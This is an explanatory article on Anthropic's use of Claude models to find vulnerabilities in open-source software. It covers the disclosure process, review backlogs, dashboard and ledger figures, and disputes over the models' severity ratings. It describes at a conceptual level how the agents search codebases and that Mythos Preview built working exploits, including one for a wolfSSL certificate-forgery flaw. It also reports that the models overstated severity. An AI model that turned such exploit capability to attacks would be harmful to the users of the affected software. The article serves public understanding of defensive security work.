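# Anthropic's 29,439 vulnerability candidates and the launch of OSS Scanner

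## How a software flaw gets from its finder to a fix

Anthropic uses its Claude AI models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in a program that an attacker can exploit. By 2 October 2026 the models had produced 29,439 candidates (distinct crashes or suspected flaws, before any check), and outside security firms had reviewed 6,123 of them. Six days later the company launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to willing projects without human review. Most of the candidates had not been reviewed, which raises the questions of whether human review was delaying the findings and what maintainers face when Anthropic skips it.

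Anyone may read, reuse and propose changes to the code of open-source software. A project's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, look after it and decide what goes into it. It takes about ten steps to get from the first suspicion of a flaw to the day users are safe from it, some done by the finder and some by the maintainer.

### One flaw, step by step

libsatchel, an invented example, is a library that unpacks compressed archives. Two volunteers maintain it in the evenings, and a popular mail server uses it to look inside attachments. Every archive begins with a header that gives the length of the file name. libsatchel copies that many bytes into a 256-byte space without checking that they fit, so an archive with a stated name length of 4,000 bytes overwrites whatever lies next in memory. This common flaw, called an out-of-bounds write, recurs throughout the findings on Anthropic's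 public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), in programs such as Wireshark and LibreOffice.

First, a person or an AI model reading the code notices the missing comparison. At this stage the flaw is only suspected, because another part of the program may already reject long names.

To find out, the finder builds an archive with a 4,000-byte name, feeds it to libsatchel and watches the program crash. That archive is the reproducer, an input or script that makes the flaw occur so that someone else can verify it. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer tool and library that runs in phones, cars and televisions. In his guide *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026), he asks for a self-contained reproducer, which the maintainers can later turn into a permanent test. If the finder leaves it out, the maintainers have to write one themselves. Building a reproducer used to be a difficult part of the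 reporter's job, but Stenberg says it now takes an AI prompt or two.

The next step is to rate the flaw's severity, which is how much harm it can do and how easily. curl's vulnerability disclosure policy has four levels. A low flaw is very hard or unlikely to trigger, and a medium one usually needs something else to go wrong before it becomes serious. A high flaw is serious by itself and not hard to exploit. A critical flaw lets a remote attacker without a login take over the system in a common configuration, with no action by the user. Many organisations instead use a numerical score called CVSS, which curl's maintainers reject as broken. For libsatchel, the rating depends on what the flaw lets an attacker do to the mail server. A stranger can reach the flaw with one email, so it is high or critical if the overwritten memory lets that stranger run code. If the worst outcome is a crash, the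 flaw may be rated low or not count as a vulnerability.

The finder then looks for duplicates in the project's public bug tracker, past advisories and newest code. This check can only be partial, because the finder can't see reports that other people have sent privately to the maintainers.

The finder sends the report to the maintainers privately, through a platform such as HackerOne or a form on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code. The report explains the flaw, names the affected version and includes the reproducer, ideally with a proposed patch. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a flaw privately and publishing the details only after a fix or a set time.

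Someone on the project acknowledges the report and the assessment begins. At curl, a well-organised project, a member of the seven-person security team usually answered within an hour, and the assessment took several members anywhere from a few hours to several days (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). libsatchel's two volunteers may need weeks, or may never answer. In that case the finder can turn to an external coordinator, a third party that brokers contact between finder and vendor (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*).

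The patch for libsatchel is one line that compares two numbers, but the maintainers must confirm that it fixes the flaw, look for the same mistake nearby and add a test. Because anyone can read an open project's code, they also have to decide when to make the fix public. GitHub offers a temporary private copy of the project where they can keep the fix until then. The curl team merges the fix for a high or critical flaw into the public code only about 48 hours before release. It used to merge fixes for low and medium flaws earlier, without mentioning security, and since 26 October 2026 it has also handled reports of those flaws in public.

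A fix reaches users only in a release. curl normally publishes one every eight weeks, so an ordinary fix can wait that long. The maintainers can release sooner if a flaw is serious. After a high-severity report on 15 September 2026, they moved the next release two weeks earlier, to 14 October. They also warn the distributors of Linux and similar systems up to seven days before a release, to give them time to prepare their own packages.

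The project publishes an advisory with the release, as the public record of the flaw. curl's advisories list the affected versions and the exact code changes that introduced and fixed the flaw. Finding these may mean testing years of old versions. An advisory usually has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which the CVE Program defines as a unique identifier for one specific vulnerability. The number lets everyone who discusses the flaw know they mean the same one. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers, and curl is one for its own code. A maintainer can also publish a GitHub Security Advisory, which has a GHSA number, and one flaw may have both numbers.

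The mail server remains vulnerable until its developers adopt the new libsatchel and its operators install the updated server. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes this step as likely to take the longest.

### The 90-day convention

Under the older practice, the software's maker decided how long the finder of a flaw should keep quiet. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software, reports that its researchers worked this way for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. The team therefore set a deadline of 90 days, after which it publishes the details whether or not a fix exists. A maker about to ship a fix can get 14 more days. If the fix arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install it. The team introduced the 14-day extension in February 2015. Of the 1,927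 flaws it handled from then until July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 during the extension, while 60 became public without a patch.

One objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that it helps attackers. Project Zero responds that turning one of its reports into a working attack takes considerable skill, that patches tend to follow soon after a missed deadline, and that a handful of unfixed flaws makes little difference to what attackers can do. The last argument depends on the number staying small. It is reasonable for sixty cases in ten years, but a finder with thousands of open reports cannot rely on it.

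In May 2026, when explaining its own policy, Anthropic described the industry convention as a 90-day disclosure window, with a wait of around 45 days after a patch. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, cut Anthropic's window to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for all others, starting with reports sent on or after 1 January 2027. It also shortened the wait after a patch to 30 days. Anthropic reasons that a long silence made sense while nobody else was likely to find the same bug, but that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Flaws that attackers already exploit keep a seven-day limit. The new deadlines do not cover AI findings that no human has reviewed.

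Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, says a maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about severity. It also promises to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports.

### How a report fails

The flaw may not be real. Suppose libsatchel's header parser, in a file the finder never opened, already rejects names longer than 255 bytes. The dangerous copy then never happens, and the finder would have discovered this by seriously trying to write a reproducer.

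A bug can also be real but have no bearing on security. A malformed archive might crash libsatchel and do nothing worse. curl's maintainers still fix crashes that a malicious server can cause, but they treat most of them as ordinary bugs, reasoning that such a server can already do comparable harm by stalling or sending enormous amounts of data.

Sometimes the maintainers already know about the flaw. Duplicate reports have become more frequent as many people run similar tools on the same code, and Stenberg noticed in 2026 that they now match each other in more detail than reports by human authors would.

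The hardest cases to judge lie outside the project's threat model, its statement of which attacks the software is meant to withstand and which inputs it trusts. If libsatchel's documentation says that only an administrator may write its configuration file, the project won't count an overflow that requires a hostile configuration file as a vulnerability, even if it reliably causes a crash. curl's policy excludes many such cases, including attacks by someone who can already write to the directory where curl saves files, flaws in test code, and problems that arise only when a programmer uses the library contrary to its documentation. A reproducer does not settle these cases, because it shows that a flaw can be triggered but not whether the project promised to prevent it. A careful outside reviewer can therefore still disagree with the maintainer about whether a flaw is a vulnerability.

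### What a wrong report costs

A wrong report that takes minutes to send can take a team most of a day to rule out. The best-known case is curl's experience in 2025. The project had run a bug bounty, a scheme that pays for valid reports, since 2019, and had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities. Then people began to submit chatbot-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, put such "AI slop" at about 20% of that year's submissions. By early July, only about 5% of the year's submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities.

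Each report occupied three or four members of curl's security team for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total, and eight reports had come in during the previous week. If every report took the same time, a 5% success rate would mean 30 to 240 hours of work for each genuine flaw. Some of Stenberg's colleagues had perhaps three hours a week to give to curl. The senders risked very little, because although HackerOne lowered the reputation of an account whose reports the team rejected, anyone could open a new account the following week. Stenberg considered charging a fee for each submission but thought it hostile for an open project.

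curl closed the bounty on 1 February 2026, and that particular problem has since gone away. By April Stenberg no longer counted slop as a problem, and 15–16% of reports proved to be real vulnerabilities, slightly better than before AI tools arrived. Many of the rest identified ordinary bugs. What remained was volume. In Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026), from May, the rate had passed one report a day, four to five times that of 2024. Better reports had not removed the cost of reading them, since roughly five in six still described no vulnerability.

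### The terms on Anthropic's dashboard

A finder who pays for checking takes some of this work off the maintainers. Anthropic hires six outside security firms to reproduce each finding, decide whether the bug is real, rate its severity and write the report that goes to the project. This process is called triage, and a finding that has been through it counts as reviewed. Anthropic's dashboard shows a running total for each stage, and the accompanying glossary (Anthropic, 2026) defines most of the terms. The table applies these terms to libsatchel.

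| Stage | What Anthropic counts | The libsatchel flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before any triage | Enters when the model notes the missing comparison |
| Reviewed | Findings that an outside firm has checked | Enters whatever the firm's verdict |
| Confirmed valid | Reviewed findings that the firm judged real | Stays in even if the maintainers knew of it or decline to fix it |
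| Reported | Findings whose report has gone to the maintainer | Enters with or without a firm's check |
| Acknowledged | Reports to which the maintainer has responded | Enters on any reply, including a rejection |
| Patched upstream | Reported flaws that the project has since fixed in its own code | Enters while the mail server may still run the old version |

Findings counted as "confirmed valid" include duplicates of flaws already reported and bugs that the maintainer will not fix, for instance because they lie outside the threat model or in code that attackers cannot normally reach. Anthropic explains that it relies on the firms for this count and learns the maintainer's view only after the report has gone out, and that a firm may also have misjudged a finding. The dashboard's "true positive rate", which is the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirm, therefore measures how often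 Claude found a real bug. The share that led to a fix the project wanted is smaller.

"Reported" findings include some that passed a firm's check and others that were disclosed directly to the maintainer without that check, sometimes at the maintainer's request. Anthropic warns that the directly disclosed findings may include false positives. The same flaw can also have up to three severity ratings, one each from Claude, the firm and the maintainer.

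Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the number of confirmed findings, though a slow one, because patches take a long time to write. The number of advisories is less useful because it includes flaws that have no patch yet, counts a flaw twice if it has both a CVE and a GHSA number, and leaves out fixes that maintainers ship without an advisory.

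## February to May 2026, when Claude scanned a thousand projects and people checked the findings

Anthropic announced its first large batch of findings in early February 2026, together with a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at the company reported more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. Some had gone unnoticed for decades, in projects that other tools had been testing for years. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, a member of Anthropic's staff or an outside researcher had validated each vulnerability.

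The researchers gave Claude a simulated computer containing each project's latest source code, ordinary programming tools, debuggers and fuzzers, which are programs that feed software random input to make it fail. They didn't tell Claude how to use any of these. The search focused on memory corruption, which includes libsatchel's overflow, because these bugs usually crash the program or trigger a tool that monitors its memory. Claude then critiqued the crashes it had found, merged duplicates and ranked the rest. In the first round, Anthropic's security researchers validated each finding and wrote the patches by hand. As the number of findings grew, the company brought in outside researchers to help.

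Three of the flaws show how this differs from fuzzing. In Ghostscript, which processes PDF and PostScript files, Claude made no progress by fuzzing or by reading the code directly. It then searched the project's past changes, found an old security fix, and looked for other places that needed the same fix but had not received it. In OpenSC, a smart card tool, it searched for functions that programmers often misuse and found code that joined pieces of text without checking their total length. Fuzzers had rarely reached that code because many conditions had to hold first. The third flaw, in the image library CGIF, came from the assumption that compressed data is never larger than the original. Claude worked out from the compression method when that assumption fails. A test suite that ran every line of CGIF could still have missed the flaw.

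Carlini and colleagues described all three as patched. On 20 February, Joe (2026), a contributor to the oss-security mailing list, looked up the fixes. CGIF's fix was in a new release, but Ghostscript's was only in the project's source code, and the latest version users could install was from the previous September.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. By then Anthropic was scanning open-source projects with an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April.

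Mythos Preview, the new model, was far better than Opus 4.6 at turning a flaw into a working attack. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave both models the flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In a second test, the researchers ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into a thousand open-source projects. Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs, and Opus 4.6 of none.

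Anthropic therefore kept the model from general release and gave it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. It argued that other developers would soon have equally capable models, and that defenders should use the time before then to fix what they could.

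The partners mostly searched their own software, where they had found more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity flaws by 22 May. These are separate from the candidates on Anthropic's dashboard, which come from the company's own scans of open-source projects.

### How a model searches a codebase

A large project has thousands of files, and most contain nothing an attacker could use. In the method Carlini and colleagues described in April, Claude first gives every file a score from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that interprets data arriving from the internet gets a 5. Many copies of Claude then start with the top-scoring files, each working on a different one so that they do not all report the same bug.

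Each copy of the model works in an isolated environment with the program and its source code. It reads the code, looks for a possible bug, runs the program to test its suspicion, and revises or drops it. At the end it either states that it found no bug or writes a report with steps to reproduce one. A final copy judges whether each reported bug is real and worth attention, which filters out faults that affect almost nobody. A thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash the machine.

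Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner that carries traffic for millions of websites, built a more elaborate version for more than fifty of its own code repositories. In the system described in Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), around fifty agents search at once, each for one type of flaw in one area. A separate agent tries to disprove every finding, and another step merges findings with the same root cause. For flaws in shared code, the system traces whether an outsider's input can reach the faulty line. Cloudflare considers this last step the most important, because a flaw is only a vulnerability if an attacker can reach it.

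A machine can check its own findings more reliably for some kinds of flaw than for others. For memory corruption, a tool called AddressSanitizer detects the forbidden memory access as it happens. Carlini and colleagues had encountered no false positives in the video library FFmpeg, and Mozilla had confirmed all 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 found and Anthropic reported. When a program has a logic flaw, such as a login function that lets the wrong person in, it keeps running normally and no tool flags the error. The researchers acknowledged that they don't have a near-perfect check for those cases.

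Cloudflare saw more false positives in languages that allow memory corruption, and it warned that a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any. The two accounts are compatible, though Cloudflare's sounds less encouraging, because Cloudflare also counted suspected bugs that no test had yet confirmed, and it had deliberately set its system to over-report. An open-source maintainer who received such a list would have to do the sorting that Cloudflare's later stages do.

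### Why Anthropic put people in between

Maintainers were already receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written reports, as curl had in 2025, and Anthropic did not want to add to them. In February its researchers said they had designed the process to keep false positives low. In April they said they sent the most severe findings to professional reviewers first, to avoid giving maintainers more work than they could manage.

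By 7 April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities found so far, which Carlini and colleagues attributed to the time this precaution took. They warned that it might "become necessary to relax our stringent human-review requirements", and promised to announce any such change in advance. As evidence that Claude's judgement was sound, they reported that human experts had given the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of 198 reviewed cases, and a rating within one level of Claude's in 98%.

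By May, the review followed a settled process, starting with the candidates that Claude rated high or critical. One of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic's own staff, took a finding and tried to reproduce it. The reviewer then decided whether the bug was real and reassessed its severity. If the bug was real, the reviewer checked whether the project had already fixed it, then wrote a detailed report for the maintainers.

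Some maintainers asked Anthropic for its unreviewed findings, and the company's staff sent them directly.

### The dashboard of 22 May

Anthropic published the first version of its dashboard on 22 May 2026, covering findings of every severity from Mythos Preview. The percentages for candidates, reports and patches in the table are calculated from the counts.

| Stage | Count on 22 May | Share |
|---|---|---|
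| Candidates | 23,019 | |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 8.3% of candidates |
| Confirmed valid | 1,726 | 90.8% of reviewed |
| Reported after review | 467 | 27% of confirmed |
| Reported directly, at the maintainer's request | 1,129 | 4.9% of candidates |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 6.9% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 1,451 | 91% of total reported |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 6.1% of total reported |
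| Advisories published | 88 | |

The remaining 21,119 candidates had not been reviewed. The dashboard described human review as the rate-limiting step, but another 1,259 findings had passed review and had not yet gone to a maintainer. Anthropic attributed this second backlog to limited capacity.

Direct disclosure already accounted for 71% of the findings maintainers had received. Most of the 1,129 findings disclosed this way were less serious, with Mythos Preview rating only 175 of them high or critical. These projects had asked for raw findings, so their willingness to receive them is weak evidence of how an average project would respond. The high acknowledgement rate calls for the same caution because it largely reflects maintainers who had invited the reports, and an acknowledgement may be no more than a reply.

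Press coverage sometimes misread the number of projects. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000, and 281 of them had received at least one report, with an average of between five and six each. The Next Web wrote that the 6,202 most serious candidates "affect more than 1,000 open-source projects", but that is the number scanned. Anthropic did not say how many of those projects had candidates. The word "disclosed" caused similar confusion. On the dashboard it meant that a report had gone privately to the maintainers, as Alan Coopersmith of Oracle pointed out the next day when he passed on Anthropic's figures to the oss-security list.

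### From 6,202 candidates to an estimate of 3,900

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the progress report that accompanied the dashboard, gave separate figures for the 6,202 candidates that Mythos Preview itself had rated high or critical. The firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 of those (90.6%) to be real bugs, and 1,094 (62.4%) to be real bugs of high or critical severity.

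Reviewers downgraded 493 of the 1,587 real bugs, or 31%, to medium or low, leaving 1,094 rated high or critical. That is much more disagreement than in April, when reviewers matched Claude's rating in 89% of 198 cases. However, the April figure covered a smaller set and counted agreement at every severity level, while the May figure covers only findings that Claude had rated high or critical. Of every 100 such findings, a maintainer could expect about 62 to deserve the rating, 28 to be real but less severe, and nine or ten not to be real.

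Anthropic then applied the 62.4% to the whole group of 6,202, which gives about 3,870. The company estimated that its scans of open-source code had already found "nearly 3,900" vulnerabilities of high or critical severity.

The estimate assumes that the 4,450 findings still waiting resembled the 1,752 already assessed. Anthropic did not present the assessed group as a random sample. Reviewers who start with the findings that look most serious or are easiest to reproduce will confirm more at first than later. If the waiting findings held up only half as often as the assessed ones, the total would be about 2,500. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out any serious flaws that the model rated medium or low.

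The 3,900 "vulnerabilities" are an estimate of how many findings the firms would uphold. The firms also confirm duplicates and bugs that maintainers won't fix, so the number of new flaws that projects would want to repair must be lower.

The percentages are also weak evidence about the other 16,817 candidates, which the model had rated medium or low. Almost all the findings the firms had reviewed came from the serious group, and only about 150 came from the rest. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic* went beyond the figures in another way, by reporting that Anthropic believed the number of severe vulnerabilities might reach 6,200. That was the model's own count before any check, and the company had said only that it expected its estimate to rise as scanning continued.

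### Maintainers ask for a slower pace

Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow its disclosures because they needed more time to design patches. Most of these reports had come through the careful route or at the project's invitation, so the maintainers were complaining about volume more than quality.

By Anthropic's estimate, maintainers had received 530 high- or critical-severity findings by 22 May and patched 75 of them. Another 827 confirmed findings had yet to be sent. The company gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still well within the 90-day window, so it expected more fixes. Some projects fix flaws without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic has to scan for those patches, so its count was probably too low. Finally, even its slow pace of disclosure was adding work for maintainers who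 already had too much.

Anthropic also said that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. Only 75 of 530 had been patched, so an average of completed repairs would include only the quickest ones until the slower ones were finished.

The same report compares the open-source programme with Claude Security, a tool Anthropic had begun selling three weeks earlier that lets companies scan their own code. Customers had already used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, against 97 patches in the open-source programme. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code with their own staff, while open-source repairs usually wait for volunteers and go through coordinated disclosure. The comparison is loose because Anthropic gave no severities for the 2,100.

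Anthropic partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation that would help maintainers process and sort reports. On 2 June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. It was also discussing with third parties how to "substantially scale up the reviewing and patching" of open-source flaws, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

### A finding that went all the way

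One of the 97 patches fixed a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs in billions of devices. When a device opens a secure connection to a website, the site presents a certificate, and the library checks its signature to confirm that a trusted authority issued it. The signature covers a digest, a short value computed from the certificate's contents. OSV's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026) records that wolfSSL failed to check that the digest was long enough and of the right type. An attacker could therefore forge a certificate and run a fake bank or email site that looked genuine to the visitor. Mythos Preview found the flaw and built a working exploit for it.

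According to Anthropic's public record of the finding, *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, the company logged the flaw and reported it to the maintainers on 26 March, and they acknowledged it the same day. They released a patch on 8 April, 13 days later, and the advisory appeared on 9 April with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. A US government assessment dated 21 April, included in MITRE's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), listed no known exploitation. Anthropic published its analysis on 2 June, 55 days after the patch, which gave users longer to update than the usual wait of around 45 days.

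Claude and the maintainers both rated the flaw critical. The record has no rating from an outside firm because Anthropic's own security team did the triage. The best-known success of the spring therefore bypassed the outside firms' queue, and the project's maintainers answered within a day. A less severe wolfSSL flaw that also allowed forged signatures, CVE-2026-5466, took the usual route through an outside firm, Calif, which reported it to the maintainers. Claude, Calif and the maintainers all rated its severity high, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl*.

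## June to September 2026, when outsiders checked the published record

Anthropic added a ledger to the dashboard of 22 May, listing individual findings without their details, so that outsiders could check the details later. It withheld the details because publishing every report in May would have given attackers a list of unpatched flaws. Coopersmith saw up to 1,611 entries in the ledger on 23 May.

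Each entry contains a fingerprint, a string of 128 characters that Anthropic calculates from its record of the finding with a standard formula, SHA-3-512. The same record always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the record from the string, or to write a different record that gives the same string. Anthropic can therefore publish the fingerprint first and the record months later, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that the two match.

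For the libsatchel overflow, the document would name the project, the version of the code and where the program copies the file name. It would also include a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, Claude's severity rating and any rating from an outside firm. The document contains a separate fingerprint for the archive that crashes the program. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the fields follow a fixed order without extra spaces, because a stray space would change the document's fingerprint.

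The ledger shows more as a finding moves towards publication.

| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before the maintainers know | The fingerprint and a commitment date |
| After the report has gone out | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the project, the type of bug and a link to the full document |

Once a fingerprint is public, Anthropic can't change the document behind it without someone noticing, for example by lowering Claude's severity rating after the maintainers disagree with it. A match also proves that the document existed when the fingerprint was published. It doesn't prove that the flaw is real, since a description of an imaginary overflow would also match its own fingerprint. Nor does it prove that the flaw is serious or that Anthropic has listed everything it found.

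The evidence about dates is weaker than Anthropic first suggested. In May, Anthropic said the ledger would prove when it had committed to a finding, and in *Disclosure ledger* it promised to publish each fingerprint immediately after an outside firm validated the finding. By November, it was saying that the commitment date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or listed the fingerprint. After the launch, Anthropic did not update the ledger until late August. If a firm confirmed a flaw in June, outsiders have only Anthropic's word that it knew about the flaw before the August update. That could matter if another researcher reported the same flaw in July.

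### Schneier's objection

On 8 June the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, accepted that Anthropic was finding many vulnerabilities, some of them dangerous. But maintainers had patched almost none of the vulnerabilities, and he saw "something fishy about the data that I don't understand". He considered it a big problem that Anthropic would not release details and expected people to trust it. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. A reader, Chris Drake, replied that Schneier couldn't know that either without the data.

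Most of the 90-day windows were still open at the time, which gave Anthropic a good answer about the low number of patches. Patrick Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), published the next day, found that only ten undisclosed findings had passed 90 days and that another 168 would do so within a month. Even then, most of the roughly 1,600 entries would still be inside the window, so the low number of patches in June was weak evidence that maintainers would not fix the flaws.

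By 20 August, even the newest of the 1,596 reports counted in May were 90 days old, so maintainers had had the usual time to fix the flaws. Anthropic's next dashboard, dated 26 August, counted 421 patches. Even if all of them fixed flaws from those 1,596 reports, maintainers had apparently patched only 26%. Software makers fixed about 85% of Google Project Zero's reports within 90 days. The comparison is rough, because most of Anthropic's first reports were unreviewed and less serious, and the company may have missed some fixes.

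Schneier's complaint about secrecy weakened somewhat over the summer, because by September outsiders could look up 202 fixed flaws in 113 projects and compare the published documents with their fingerprints. Garrity had described the 168 findings due by early July as a test of whether Anthropic would follow its disclosure policy. But in November Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports had passed the 90-day deadline without being published, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. Outsiders still can't inspect most of the candidates, because the ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report.

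### The dashboard of 26 August

The table compares the May totals with the August totals reported by EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and by Garrity.

| Stage | 22 May | 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 5,008 |
| Confirmed valid | 1,726 | 4,576 |
| Confirmed as a share of reviewed | 90.8% | 91.4% |
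| Patched upstream | 97 | 421 |

Between the two dates the firms reviewed another 3,108 findings and confirmed 2,850 of them, or 91.7%. The confirmation rate had not dropped as they reviewed more. But they were still prioritizing the findings that looked most serious, so the rate may not hold for the 21,145 candidates that remained unreviewed.

### VulnCheck's count of the ledger

On 8 September, Garrity (2026) examined the updated ledger entry by entry in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. He works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, and his article ends by inviting readers to try its products. Anyone can repeat his counts from the public ledger, so this commercial interest is more of a concern for his interpretation than for his numbers.

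He found 2,736 entries. Anthropic had marked 202 as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and two as duplicates. Another 2,096 had been sent to maintainers but had no recorded fix, and 191 had not been sent yet.

Garrity divided the 202 entries marked as fixed by all 26,153 candidates and calculated that 0.8% of findings had been fixed. That figure accurately measures the whole programme's progress, but it poorly measures how maintainers responded to the reports, because they could not fix flaws nobody had told them about. Of the 2,298 entries that had reached a maintainer and were still active, 8.8% were marked as fixed. The dashboard's larger total of 421 patches would give a higher share.

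In 18 cases the project had released a patch before Anthropic reported the flaw. This is evidence that Claude had found real flaws, since someone else had also thought them worth fixing, but it also means some reports arrived too late to be useful. Garrity had noticed the same problem in June, citing an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic's report. He expected such cases to become more common as unreported findings got older.

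### Why the ledger had 202 fixes and the dashboard 421

Delayed publication probably explains much of the difference. The ledger names a project only when a finding's disclosure window closes, and at the time Anthropic generally waited 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. Garrity could match all 202 fixed entries to projects, which suggests that Anthropic marks an entry as fixed only once it has revealed the finding. If so, a patch released on 1 August would have counted towards the dashboard's total straight away, while the ledger entry would have stayed at "disclosed" until mid-September.

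The dashboard and the ledger also use different definitions, which makes the gap harder to explain. The dashboard counts only patches that arrived after the report, so its total of 421 should exclude the 18 flaws that projects had fixed earlier, while the ledger can list them as fixed.

Garrity also noted that the dashboard counted 462 advisories for 421 patched findings. Both figures can be right, since the advisory total can count a flaw twice and include flaws without a patch. Other differences look more like mistakes. The main ledger contained 82 CVE numbers, while Anthropic's separate CVE list had 70. For GitHub advisories, the totals were 77 and 49. Part of the difference may exist because Anthropic lists a number separately only after the organisation that assigned it has published the record.

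Garrity suspected that Anthropic had used AI to help compile the ledger and had not checked it enough. One gap was CVE-2026-4747, a FreeBSD flaw and the only Mythos Preview discovery with a CVE number in the April announcement. Garrity could not find it in the ledger in June, though Anthropic had added it by November. The dashboard's glossary now explains how the company corrects errors in published advisory numbers and patch dates. Poireault (2026) asked Anthropic to comment on a later version of Garrity's analysis but had received no response when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* was published.

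### Claude's severity ratings and the maintainers'

Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity reported that Claude had called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers had called 51.3% high or critical.

A smaller comparison also found that Mythos Preview rated flaws as more severe than outside reviewers did. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Echo, a software supply chain company, examined 27 findings with CVE numbers. Mythos Preview rated 23 of them high or critical. Maintainers and independent scorers put 17 at those levels, and upheld only one of the model's eight critical ratings. The model overstated the severity of 13 findings and understated that of one, a flaw in the data-processing tool jq.

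In two of the downgraded reports, Mythos Preview had missed how people set up and run the software, which is difficult to learn from the source code. In Temporal Server, which runs multi-step jobs for other programs, the model reported a critical flaw that let an attacker control jobs in other users' areas. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10, or low, because the attacker would already need an area with a privileged internal credential and could affect only jobs they knew about. The model also rated a flaw in MinIO, a storage server, as critical. An outside firm lowered this to high, and the maintainers to medium, because an attacker would already need an administrator's token and could only read data.

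Anthropic gives a similar explanation, that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude can't see. Garrity suggested that instructions from a specialist in severity ratings might improve Claude's results. He also criticised the ledger for leaving out the individual measurements behind a CVSS score, such as whether an attacker needs a login. Without them, outsiders often can't tell why two ratings differ.

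Some of the gap would exist even if Claude and the maintainers were equally strict on average. The findings Claude rates highest go to maintainers first, so maintainers are likely to see the flaws it overrated before those it underrated, and their ratings of this early group will tend to be lower than Claude's. The size of this effect is unknown, so the 40-point difference does not directly measure how much Claude overrates flaws.

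The outside firms agreed with Claude's severity ratings much more often than the maintainers did. In the November ledger, the firms gave exactly the same rating as Claude in 88.0% of 1,868 cases. Claude rated 1,430 of these findings high or critical, and the firms kept 1,373 (96%) at one of those two levels. The comparable figure for confirmed bugs in May was 69%.

The ledger probably gives a flattering picture because Anthropic gives priority to serious flaws when it sends reports, so a finding that a firm downgrades is less likely to appear. Anthropic also says the firms tend to give lower ratings because they take each project's rules into account, but on this list they rated 1,411 findings high or critical, only 19 fewer than Claude. The maintainers' ratings cover a different set of findings, but the comparison suggests that a report could pass outside review and still look much less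 serious to the project that received it.

### Five findings in curl

Garrity thought the ledger fitted what had happened at curl in May. Daniel Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the Alpha-Omega project offered him access to Mythos Preview. He signed a contract, but the access was delayed for weeks. Someone who already had the model eventually scanned curl for him and sent the curl project the report, which arrived on 6 May.

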